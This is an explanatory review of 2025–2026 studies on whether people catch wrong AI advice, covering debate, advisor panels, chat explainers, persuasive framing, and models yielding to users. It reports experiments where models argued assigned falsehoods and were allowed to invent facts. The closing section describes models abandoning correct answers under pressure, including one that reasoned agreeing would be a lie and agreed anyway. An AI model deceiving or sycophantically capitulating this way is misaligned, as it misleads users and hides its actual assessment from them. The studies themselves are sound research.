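In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Each decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and an open preference. For example, participants buying a smart lock needed it installed within a week but could choose whether to install it themselves or have someone else do it. Half of the participants first answered questions about two of the three preferences.

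Each participant judged three prepared answers, one without errors and two that each broke one requirement. All three respected the preferences people had stated. For example, an assistant might suggest a lock that the buyer could install personally, as requested, but that would take two weeks to arrive, breaking the delivery requirement. Participants could spot the error just by comparing the answer with the requirements listed on the same screen.

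| | No questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed the specific error | 50% | 40% |
| Time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Acceptance of the assistant's answers rose by about 14 points when participants had answered questions. The gap in acceptance between correct and faulty answers only went from 22 points to 24, so the questions had almost no effect on how well people told them apart. Participants who had answered questions also felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although they didn't trust the assistant significantly more.

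People who got questions from the assistant accepted more faulty answers than people who got none, mostly when the error was in a part the assistant had asked about. They accepted those answers 60% of the time. When the error was in the part the questions did not cover, they accepted the answer 43% of the time, close to the 39% among people who got no questions. They were also less likely to point out the error if the assistant had asked about that part (23% compared with 37%).

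Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. People may feel that this part of the decision is settled once they have discussed the installation, or they may read less critically because the answer fits what they asked for. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because questions and personalised answers always came together.

People could refuse an answer because they thought it was wrong or because they wanted changes as a matter of taste. Requests based on taste fell from 19% of answers to 11% when the assistant had asked questions first, so some of the higher acceptance of correct answers is a real benefit of asking. But a better fit to someone's taste doesn't justify accepting an answer with an error, such as a lock that would arrive a week late. People also sometimes let errors through knowingly. When participants later said they had noticed the error in a paragraph, they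 had still left the paragraph unchanged 24% of the time.

### Two AIs on opposite sides

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped each debater would expose the other's misleading arguments, so the judge wouldn't need to know enough to spot them alone.

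Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They assign the consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. This makes the tests unusually informative about whether judges can tell correct advice from incorrect advice, because following the consultant more often doesn't by itself raise accuracy. In a debate, an AI argues for each answer, so the judge can't follow both.

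*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier results on debate. In the first experiments, short debates about reading passages did not help judges. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues reported that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges in the same kind of setting, and that judges did better when the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive. But another 2024 study found that, without a hidden text, judges who read a debate did not consistently outperform judges who answered the question on their own.

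An AI can tell the officer something new if it has read an applicant's essay that he hasn't. If he and both AIs have the same file, a debate can only help him interpret it.

Two newer studies tested whether debate can correct what people already believe. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about the disease. Carro and colleagues used ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and the history of supersonic aircraft. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each wrote three arguments of up to 100 words without knowing what the judge believed. Each participant judged only one case, and 507 people took part across five experiments.

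| Correct answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy in both, and consultancy did not. Neither format rewards people for following an AI more often, so this is better evidence than most experiments on advice provide that people became better at telling correct claims from incorrect ones. In the COVID-19 experiment, accuracy among people with mainstream views fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after they heard from a single consultant, and rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after debate. Consultancy also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

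The debate group's gain in the science experiment may partly reflect its low starting accuracy. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief, and the debate group began well below the 50% expected from guessing. Anything that made those judges doubt their beliefs would have moved the group toward 50%, even if the debate gave no indication of which answers were correct. The consultancy group started at 51%, so it could not improve in this way. The two groups finished 9 percentage points apart, and the debate group still got more than four answers in ten wrong.

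Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief helps people answer related questions. For example, someone who learns from a debate that supersonic airliners flew commercially should find it easier to answer a question about an accident involving one. Accuracy on such questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the data don't establish their claim that the benefit transfers. Their best result came from a weighted vote of several judges, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

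Consultancy is a weak baseline for someone choosing an assistant, because the researchers tell the consultant to defend a false answer half the time. An ordinary assistant gives the answer that its model rates most likely, and a strong model would probably be right about most of these claims. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore doesn't show that debate works better than an honest recommendation from the same model.

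Whether debate helps also depends on what the debaters know. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at classifying answers. The officer's regression was right about only two of the four difficult applicants, so hearing two language models argue from its output might not help him decide whom to admit.

### Several advisers and the pressure to agree

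A designer can also ask several models for their own opinions, rather than assigning them sides, and show the officer all of them so that he can see whether they agree. *More Isn't Always Better* tested panels of one, three and five AI advisers with 348 people on a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Participants predicted whether a person had a high income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Each adviser was a decision tree that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o turned its reasons into a short explanation.

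A panel can improve accuracy even if people are no better at judging its advice than a single adviser's. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority is right 78% of the time. With five advisers, it is right 84% of the time. Participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but having five did not improve accuracy further. This may be partly because all the trees were trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many mistakes.

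Disagreement could also help people decide which advice to doubt. Under the same assumptions, a panel of three is right 93% of the time when it is unanimous, but when it splits two to one, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Someone who readily accepted unanimous advice and examined split decisions more closely would be distinguishing well between more and less reliable advice.

When the AIs largely agreed, people tended to rely on them too much, much as a unanimous group can sway a person who privately disagrees. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, participants gave an obviously wrong answer in 37% of trials on average when everyone else had given it. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. When the AIs' opinions were widely split, however, people became confused and relied on the advice less appropriately.

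The accuracy gain from small panels isn't good evidence that people got better at following advice only when it was right, because they could have achieved it by following a more accurate majority. A lone dissenter made people follow the others less often, but this makes them more selective only if dissent is more common when the majority is wrong.

In a debate, one side always objects, even when the right decision about an applicant is obvious, so an objection isn't evidence that a case is doubtful. Disagreement within a panel of models can be, provided that the models don't all make the same mistakes. The officer's regression was trained on 70 applicant files. Four more models trained on the same files would probably agree with it about the GPA, and he would learn very little from their agreement.

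## Does conversation help people recognise wrong advice?

A panel of models shows the officer several opinions at once but doesn't let him question them, as he could in a conversation. If an assistant recommends rejecting an applicant because of her test scores, he can ask how much the scores matter for someone with such strong letters. The case for a wrong recommendation probably has a weak point, and he might find it by asking a few good questions.

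The worry is that conversation would make the officer more willing to follow advice in general, but no better at spotting bad advice. A language model can give a fluent, friendly answer to any question, whether or not the recommendation is right, and each answer gives him another reason to agree.

### A chat window on a loan model

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, compared chats with a more ordinary way of presenting explanations. They asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications each. Participants answered first, then saw the AI's recommendation and gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time. Everyone saw the same recommendations, but the five groups differed in how they could look into the reasons:

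- One group saw only the recommendation.
- A dashboard let people click through five kinds of explanation, such as which attributes mattered most and what minimal change to the application would reverse the prediction.
- A scripted chat offered the same explanations through buttons.
- Another scripted chat also steered people toward the three attributes behind their own first answer, an idea borrowed from Miller's evaluative AI.
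- A chat built on GPT-4 let people type any question, then chose a suitable explanation and put it into words.

| | Accuracy | Agreed with the AI | Switched to correct advice (RAIR) | Resisted wrong advice (RSR) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% | 52 min |
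| Scripted chat about the person's own reasons | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% | 45 min |
| Language-model chat | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% | 62 min |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Every kind of explanation made people agree with the AI more often and give up more of the correct answers they had started with. The language-model group spent nearly twice as long on the study but resisted wrong advice in only 11% of cases, significantly less often than the dashboard group.

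Each person saw only three wrong recommendations, so the RSR figures are noisy. A check using average accuracy and agreement implies that people who saw only the recommendation ended up agreeing with about 76% of the AI's correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones. With the dashboard, the figures were about 86% and 85%, and with the language model about 87% and 93%. These are rough estimates from rounded averages, but they suggest that, compared with the dashboard, the freedom to ask anything led people to accept more wrong advice and hardly any more correct advice.

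The paper's hypothesis test found no significant difference in how well people felt they understood the AI, although its abstract says the conversational interface improved understanding. The language-model group also did worst on an objective measure of understanding, which compared the attributes people named as important with those that drove the prediction. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something much better than they do.

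The language-model assistant was designed only to explain how the model had reached its prediction when people asked, though, not to look for reasons why the prediction might be wrong. He and colleagues also ran this group as a follow-up outside their pre-registered plan, so its result needs replication more than the others do.

### Five conversations with an adviser

Wrong advice is harder to recognise when an adviser argues for an answer than when it explains a prediction. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments with an adviser that argued for answers, and registered their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence. One question asked whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball,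 would be smoother than the ball. The students in the early experiments got about half the questions right.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with the adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. On the first four, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the main outcome was how often participants switched to its answer.

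Jones and colleagues instructed a language model, acting as the adviser, to defend an assigned answer as persuasively as possible and allowed it to make things up. Their experiments therefore test persuasion and can't show how people would do with an assistant that weighs reasons on both sides and recommends the answer it rates most likely to be correct.

Two of the experiments used GPT-4.5 and differed only in whether students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The 123 students in one experiment did, and the 128 in the other did not. The last question was one that each student had been very unsure about, and the adviser answered it correctly for about half of them.

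| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Switched to its answer, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Feedback made students less willing to follow an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row, but most still followed it. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no difference. With feedback, students were no more likely to resist false claims than true ones. They switched to the adviser's answer 76% of the time when it was true and 82% when it was false, and their accuracy on the last question fell from 51% to 47%.

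Students did notice that something was wrong. Those who had received feedback rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, although 61% of them had just followed its advice. They were much less sure why it had been wrong, and rated "made errors" and "was told to mislead" as about equally likely.

Another experiment, with 420 students, made the adviser's task much harder by making the last question the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser was always wrong about this question, so everyone who switched made a mistake. Half the students had a conversation, and the rest saw a one-line hint that gave an answer without reasons. Jones and colleagues assigned feedback at random.

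| Switched from a correct answer to a wrong one | Conversation | One-line hint |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, adviser previously always right | 67% | 25% |
| Feedback, adviser previously always wrong | 21% | 6% |
| No feedback, adviser previously always right | 38% | 19% |
| No feedback, adviser previously always wrong | 48% | 16% |

Overall, 42% of students abandoned a correct answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after the hint. Without feedback, the gap between the 48% and the 38% could be due to chance, so the adviser's record again had no detectable effect.

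The paper describes the contrast between 67% and 21% as calibration. People clearly did learn from feedback which adviser to trust, but that is a different skill from recognising a wrong argument. The adviser was wrong on the last question in both groups, and students who had seen it be right four times were three times as likely to abandon a correct answer. Feedback changed how readily they accepted advice, which signal detection theory calls their criterion. The same happened with hints, which contain no argument to judge, so people may have learned only how often the source was right.

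Most students didn't probe very far. Across all four experiments, they asked probing questions in half of the conversations and openly disagreed in 31%. In the first experiment, a typical conversation lasted just over a minute. In the experiment without feedback, students were persuaded slightly less in longer conversations, but length made no clear difference in the later experiments. Students had no financial incentive to answer correctly and couldn't look anything up, so a careful professional might do better.

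### When true claims had an advantage

The experiments also give some support to the idea that conversation helps people recognise wrong advice. During the first four conversations of the experiment with hints, students without feedback switched to the adviser's answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% when it was false. With hints, students were no more likely to switch to a true answer (25%) than to a false one (32%). This may be because an adviser in a conversation has to defend its answer, which can be hard when the answer is false, whereas a hint can't contradict itself. However, one adviser was always right and the other always wrong, so students may have responded to the adviser rather than to the particular claim.

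To avoid that problem, Jones and colleagues pooled conversations from all four experiments in which the truth of the claim did not depend on the adviser's record. Language models persuaded people 81% of the time with true claims and 71% with false ones. The gap grew with people's confidence in their first answer, from about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 points at 90%. Nearly all of that increase came from people whose first answer was right, who were harder to persuade the more confident they were.

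People who already know the answer, and so need advice least, can therefore use a conversation to catch a false claim, at least sometimes. Confidence was a poor guide to knowledge, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were somewhat more accurate at first, but no harder to persuade. Enjoying effortful thinking did offer a little protection, as it had in the meal experiment with cognitive forcing.

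Some of the advantage for true claims came from the adviser giving up. The language models abandoned their position in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 where they defended the truth. If the conversations where the adviser gave up are excluded, the overall gap between true and false claims falls just short of statistical significance. However, the models gave up more often when the participant had disagreed from the start, so some participants may have earned the concession with good objections. Excluding these cases could hide the kind of success that a deliberative assistant is supposed to produce.

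### Are human advisers easier to see through?

For the last experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online and replaced some of the language models with other participants, who got the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. The model this time was GPT-5, and all decision-makers received feedback. On the last question, they were about 90% confident in their first answers, about half of which were right.

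| Switched to the adviser's answer on the last question | Language model | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser previously always right | 90% | 51% |
| Adviser previously right half the time | 55% | 45% |
| The adviser's claim was true | 78% | 65% |
| The adviser's claim was false | 63% | 33% |

The language model was more persuasive than human advisers from the first conversation, before it had any track record. Across all conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant, participants' final answers matched the model's 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. Nobody told participants who was advising them, but 94% of those who talked to the model correctly judged it to be an AI.

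The model persuaded more people than human advisers did, but this did not make it more useful. The rates for true and false claims imply that people ended up right about 58% of the time after talking to the model and 66% after talking to a human. People who resisted a human's advice were more often right to do so than people who resisted the model's. This comparison is tentative because the difference between the two truth advantages (32 points for humans and 15 for the model) was not statistically significant.

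People recognised the human advisers' false claims mainly when the advisers had to argue against what they had originally believed. In those cases, advisers succeeded 74% of the time with true claims and 26% with false ones. When they argued for their own first answer, the rates were 56% and 43%, a gap that could be chance. An assistant that makes an honest mistake is more like an adviser defending their own first answer. The officer might catch a bad liar by asking questions but still miss an error that his adviser sincerely believes, or one that a model states as confidently as everything else.

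### Models with no instruction to persuade

Answers became more accurate after ordinary advice in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The study gave questions from the American medical licensing exam to 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered, read an analysis that one of eight language models had written beforehand, and could then revise their answer. They couldn't reply to the analysis. Over 939 responses, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after participants read it.

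| What people did after reading the analysis | AI's answer was right | AI's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a wrong answer to the correct one | 36.4% | 17.4% |
| Changed a correct answer to a wrong one | 5.6% | 10.3% |

People were evidently better than random at using the analyses, since they made more good changes and fewer bad ones when the AI was right. Their larger failing was caution, because they left most of their wrong answers uncorrected even when the AI had the right one. The models were right in 65% of the responses, so someone who accepted every answer would have scored higher than the 57.5%.

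According to the paper, the rarer cases in which people abandoned a correct answer are more concerning. They made up 2.8% of responses on average across the models. Of the eight models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro had no such cases, and a small open model had the most, at 6.6%. Each model accounts for only about 117 responses on average, so a rate of 2% or 3% means a few people, and differences between the better models may be due to chance.

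Cheng and colleagues call the underlying problem rhetorical misalignment. It occurs when a model presents information in a way that leads a person to a worse decision than a rational reader would make with the same information. One participant had correctly judged that a patient with earwax and good hearing needed nothing further, then changed the answer after reading in the analysis that the patient might have undiagnosed hearing loss. In 58.9% of the written rationales the researchers coded, people deferred to the AI as a reliable or expert source.

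The experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the wording, because the analyses differed in content as well as style, and no group reconsidered its answers without an analysis. Some people will abandon a correct answer whatever they read, which may partly explain why people changed 5.6% of correct answers to wrong ones even when the AI agreed with the original answer. Cheng and colleagues then varied the language while keeping the information the same, but they tested this on language models that simulated decision-makers, not on people.

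### Persuasive wording, warmth and tailoring

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) showed 320 people predictions from GPT-4o about whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Some saw only the prediction, while others also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

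None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. The neutral explanation made people follow the AI more often than the prediction alone, so even neutral reasons can persuade. The extreme explanation had less effect, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with correct ones. People who saw only the prediction seemed better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones.

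Chatbots also influence people through tone. In the conversations Jones and colleagues studied, an adviser that flattered the participant in its opening message was more likely to persuade them. This is only a correlation, and a controlled experiment suggests the opposite. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people in the United Kingdom about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. In the scenario, experts had recommended setting aside money for the barrier's risks. An assistant built on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts were exaggerating.

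Some participants got a warm assistant, which praised their questions and used emojis. Some got answers tailored to their background, with analogies from their work or hobbies. Others got both, or a plain assistant with neither. The plain assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each made the drop about 7 points smaller on a 100-point scale, but the combination was about as persuasive as the plain version.

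None of this detectably changed what people decided. In every version, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat, while only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it approved it afterwards. The budget question has no correct answer, so these figures measure the assistant's influence, not the quality of anyone's decision. Everyone talked to an assistant, so it is unclear how many would have changed their minds by thinking again on their own.

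Tailoring had the opposite effect when people ranked investments. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three comparably attractive pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a preset ranking, and rank them again. Matching the AI's style of speech to the person's personality had no reliable effect on the rankings. When the AI tailored its arguments to the person's demographics and values, the share who reconsidered their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%. The AI's recommendation and evidence were the same in both cases.

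The findings may conflict because the flood assistant's analogies contained no information about floods, whereas the investment adviser connected its evidence to what the person wanted from an investment. An admissions assistant that has learned that the officer values research experience could likewise lead with the research of every applicant it recommends, including those it has misjudged.

Users might not blame an assistant for influencing them. Participants in the stock experiment felt more influenced by the tailored arguments but didn't rate the AI as more correct or more trustworthy, so a satisfaction survey would have missed most of the effect.

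### What over-reliance looks like in a chat

Final answers show that someone accepted an error, but not how it happened. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people working with GPT-4. The tasks were to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted errors in the model's answers, such as a wrong admission price, and told it to stand by them. They then measured how much the errors affected each person's work.

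To find patterns, the researchers split the recordings into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar sequences of actions. Five patterns were associated with high or low over-reliance.

| Behaviour | People who relied on the errors more | People who relied on them less |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, in the trip task | Pasted five or six long passages a minute, without editing | Pasted one to three, and often edited them |
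| Start of the task | – | Read the task closely before turning to the AI |
| Ranking equipment | Returned to the AI's list for each item | Read the AI's answer, then ranked the items alone |
| Editing a summary | Scrolled quickly and pasted large blocks | Found and changed particular passages |
| Pausing before a prompt | Hesitated, asked the AI, then accepted its answer | – |

The last pattern matters most for deliberation, although it comes from only nine people. These participants seem to have had doubts, and they raised them with the same model that had made the error and had been instructed to justify it. Asking that model a follow-up question is not an independent check, even though it feels like checking. In the trip task, participants could have used the search engine on the same screen to identify many of the planted errors.

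The patterns are correlations. People who edit what they paste may know more or care more about the task, so forcing everyone to edit might not help. The method could still help decide when to interrupt. An assistant that detects five long pastes in a minute could ask the user to verify one of them, without interrupting careful users.

### Why some experiments look better

The admissions assistant, ChatGPT's explanations of LSAT questions and debate between two AIs had more encouraging results. Several design differences help explain this.

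One factor is how often the AI was right. The medical exam models were more accurate than their readers, so moving toward the models' answers raised readers' scores on balance. The advisers in the experiment with hints were wrong on every question, so any move toward their answers did harm. The admissions assistant was wrong half the time, but it hardly changed anyone's judgement.

Whether people recognise wrong advice also depends on what they can check for themselves. An LSAT question contains the information a reader needs to test an argument about it. A loan application doesn't show whether income should count for more than credit history, and neither does an explanation of the model's prediction. Physics puzzles fall somewhere in between. People who understand why a claim is false can resist it, but those who are guessing have no way to counter a page of confident reasoning. The officer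 can most easily catch a mistake about something in the file, such as a misread transcript, and will find it hardest to judge a claim about how similar applicants usually turn out.

In the study by Jones and colleagues, feedback exposed an adviser that was always wrong, but it helps less with real assistants. They are usually right, so feedback mostly encourages people to trust them. In an experiment by Marusich and colleagues, participants saw the correct answer after each decision, and explanations still made them follow more wrong predictions. People also get no prompt feedback on many decisions. An admissions officer may wait years to learn how a student did, and never learns how rejected applicants would have done.

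The remaining difference is whether the system invites disagreement. In a debate, a second AI supplies the objection, and the admissions assistant asked people to defend their own objections. The loan assistant explained the prediction only after people asked questions. People probably resist bad advice better when the system has already shown them an objection.

The evidence for this is thin, however. The scripted loan chat that steered people back to their own reasons was also meant to make them compare their view with the AI's. Yet people using it resisted only 26% of the wrong advice, about the same as with the other scripted chat. The more successful systems also differed from it in their tasks, models and time limits. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to give two groups the same assistant, with the same facts and errors, and have it ask only one group for objections.

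## When should the AI change its own opinion?

An assistant that asks for objections also needs a way to respond to them. If the officer points out that an applicant's university marks unusually strictly, the AI should probably rate her GPA more highly. If he only repeats that he disagrees, it should keep its opinion. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distinction with a team lead who believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. An assistant shouldn't accept this just because he insists, but it should if he produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it.

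### The admissions assistant's formula

Ma and colleagues turned this decision into arithmetic. After an exchange about an attribute, the software combines the two current opinions into a weighted average:

new AI opinion = [(1 − U) × AI's opinion + S × person's opinion] ÷ (1 − U + S)

Here, U is the AI's uncertainty (in the earlier formulas, it was under-reliance), and S is the score that GPT-3.5 gives the person's argument. Both range from 0 to 1.

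Suppose the AI rates the effect of the applicant's GPA at +13 points and the officer rates it at −5. If U is 0.4 and S is 0.6, both opinions get a weight of 0.6, so the AI moves to the midpoint, +4. Its overall prediction for this applicant then falls by 9 points, from 65% to 56%.

The AI sensibly changes its opinion more when it is uncertain and less when the argument is weak. With an argument score of 0.2, it would only drop to +8.5. The results are odder at the extremes. A completely certain AI still moves halfway to the officer's opinion if his argument gets a perfect score, and a completely uncertain one fully adopts his opinion even if his argument scores 0.01.

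An average always lies between the two numbers, so the AI can only move toward the person's. Suppose the officer justifies his −5 by claiming that a 3.6 is ordinary for an engineering student, but the data show that most engineering applicants have much lower grades. He has inadvertently pointed to a good reason to value this GPA more, so the AI should go above +13, but the formula lowers its number.

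Averaging also misses the extra confidence that agreement can justify. If two people start from 50% and each has separate evidence that justifies 70%, someone with both pieces of evidence should be at about 84%, because the odds go from 1 to 2.33 with the first piece and to 5.44 with the second. Averaging the two estimates gives only 70%.

The argument score creates a different problem, because a well-worded argument can score high whether or not it is true. GPT-3.5 doesn't check the officer's claim against the admissions data when grading it. A well-worded false claim about grade inflation could easily outscore a true remark typed in a hurry. If the false claim scored 0.9 and the true remark 0.2, the AI would end up at +2.2 after the false claim and +8.5 after the true remark.

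An officer may also be able to change the AI's opinion by repeating the same argument. The formula starts from the AI's current opinion, so if the software applies it again after each message, an officer who keeps scoring 0.6 could move the AI's opinion of the GPA from favorable to unfavorable (from +13 to +4, then −0.5, then −2.75).

Of the 48 people who used the assistant, 25 said these changes of opinion improved the experience, and 19 felt that it had listened to them and respected their views. But 11 thought it changed its opinion too much, and 13 didn't understand why or how it had done so. One man wondered whether he had persuaded the AI or it was just programmed to react to his judgements. His suspicion was reasonable, because with this formula any argument that scores above zero changes the AI's opinion. All 48 had an AI that could change its opinion, so the experiment can't show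 whether that ability made their decisions better or worse.

### Models that follow the doctor

An ordinary chatbot has no such formula. How far it changes its opinion depends on its training and on everything in the conversation, including the user's opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how much a doctor's opinion changes an AI's recommendations in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*.

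They used 61 case records from the New England Journal of Medicine and eight language models, from GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Pro. Several models ran with different amounts of reasoning, which made 21 configurations. Each configuration worked on every case under three conditions, 20 times per condition:

- It saw only the case.
- It also saw an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the correct one, and the expert's recommended next steps.
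- It also saw a misleading version, with the correct diagnosis removed and next steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest.

The models were instructed to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the doctor. Their answers still moved closer to the doctor's list, as GPT-4's had in the diagnosis trial by Everett and colleagues. When the models were given the expert's input, the share of answers that repeated at least three of the expert's next steps rose from 20% to 54%.

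Expert input made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely, on average, to include the correct diagnosis in their own lists, and the gain was significant in all 21 configurations. Misleading input made them 5.4 points less likely to include it, on average. This loss was significant in 14 configurations and ranged from almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o.

These averages aren't a fair test of whether models learn more from good advice than they lose from bad advice. The expert's list contained the answer, so a model could improve just by copying it. The misleading list left the answer out but didn't argue against it. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate better reasoning from copying.

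The misleading next steps show the danger more directly. Clinicians rated 246 of them by the harm they could do to a patient.

| Potential harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The table gives averages across all configurations and includes any steps the models would have proposed unprompted. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once. Judging by the right-hand column, a simple safeguard is to run the model 20 times and keep only the recommendations that appear in most of the answers. This filter kept 73% of the expert's helpful steps.

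### Open to correction, or just easy to move?

In another part of the study, after the model chose a diagnosis, the simulated doctor argued against it. The doctor argued for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if the model was right. Lopez and colleagues call a model corrigible if it gives up wrong answers and resilient if it keeps right ones.

| | Gave up a wrong diagnosis for the correct one | Gave up the correct diagnosis for a wrong one |
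|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3 80B, no reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o and Llama agreed with almost anything, so a doctor learns nothing from persuading them. Qwen3 with reasoning had the opposite fault and hardly changed its opinion for anyone.

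Reasoning made GPT-5 much better at resisting wrong arguments and much worse at accepting correct ones. In signal detection terms, its ability to tell the two apart didn't improve (d′ went from about 1.2 to 0.9), but its criterion shifted far toward keeping its own answer. Suppose GPT-5 is initially right on 60 of 100 cases, and the doctor always argues for a different diagnosis, which is correct whenever GPT-5 is wrong. Without reasoning, GPT-5 would keep 33 of its 60 correct answers and fix 35 of its 40 mistakes. With reasoning, it would keep 56 and fix 11. Either way, it would end up right on about 67 cases (the counts are rounded).

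Which version is better therefore depends on the doctor. The stubborn version is safer if the doctor is usually wrong when he disagrees with it, and the flexible version is better if he is usually right. A model with no information about the user's track record can't distinguish between these two kinds of doctor.

The content of the argument did matter to most models. In 20 of the 21 configurations, they gave in to plausible wrong diagnoses more often than to implausible ones. Supporting reasons usually made a wrong diagnosis more persuasive, but they had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It gave up a correct diagnosis 43% of the time when the doctor gave reasons and 74% when the doctor only asserted the alternative. It may have treated a bare assertion as a professional's judgement but examined the reasons when the doctor gave them, though the study can't confirm this.

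The researchers found that a simple remedy worked fairly well, which was to add a statement to the doctor's input that he wasn't confident in his reasoning. The three models they tested were then able to include the correct diagnosis again despite misleading input, and they still benefited from expert input. The added statement did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous next steps. The remedy also relies on doctors to know when they are unsure, and the most harmful input may well come from doctors who are confident and wrong.

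No real doctor made a decision in these simulations, and the arguments were short and polished. Some of the cases may also have been in the models' training data, which would make the models look more resistant than they are.

### What happens under repeated pressure

Newer models still give in if a mistaken user keeps arguing. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who is confident, mistaken and impossible to convince. This simulated user asked a question that contained a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight, then challenged the tested model's answer for up to 25 turns, with a new argument each time. The researchers recorded a collapse when the tested model stated the falsehood as a general truth.

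| Collapsed on 100 false assumptions | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

(Between 2% and 8% of these were questions on which the model didn't give the correct position in the first place.)

Often the model hadn't changed its assessment, though a user who saw only the reply would think they had persuaded it. In the traffic light conversation, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie, then agreed in its reply. Among the collapses that Tang and colleagues could check, the reasoning still contained the correct fact in 83% of those by DeepSeek and Gemini and in half of those by Claude.

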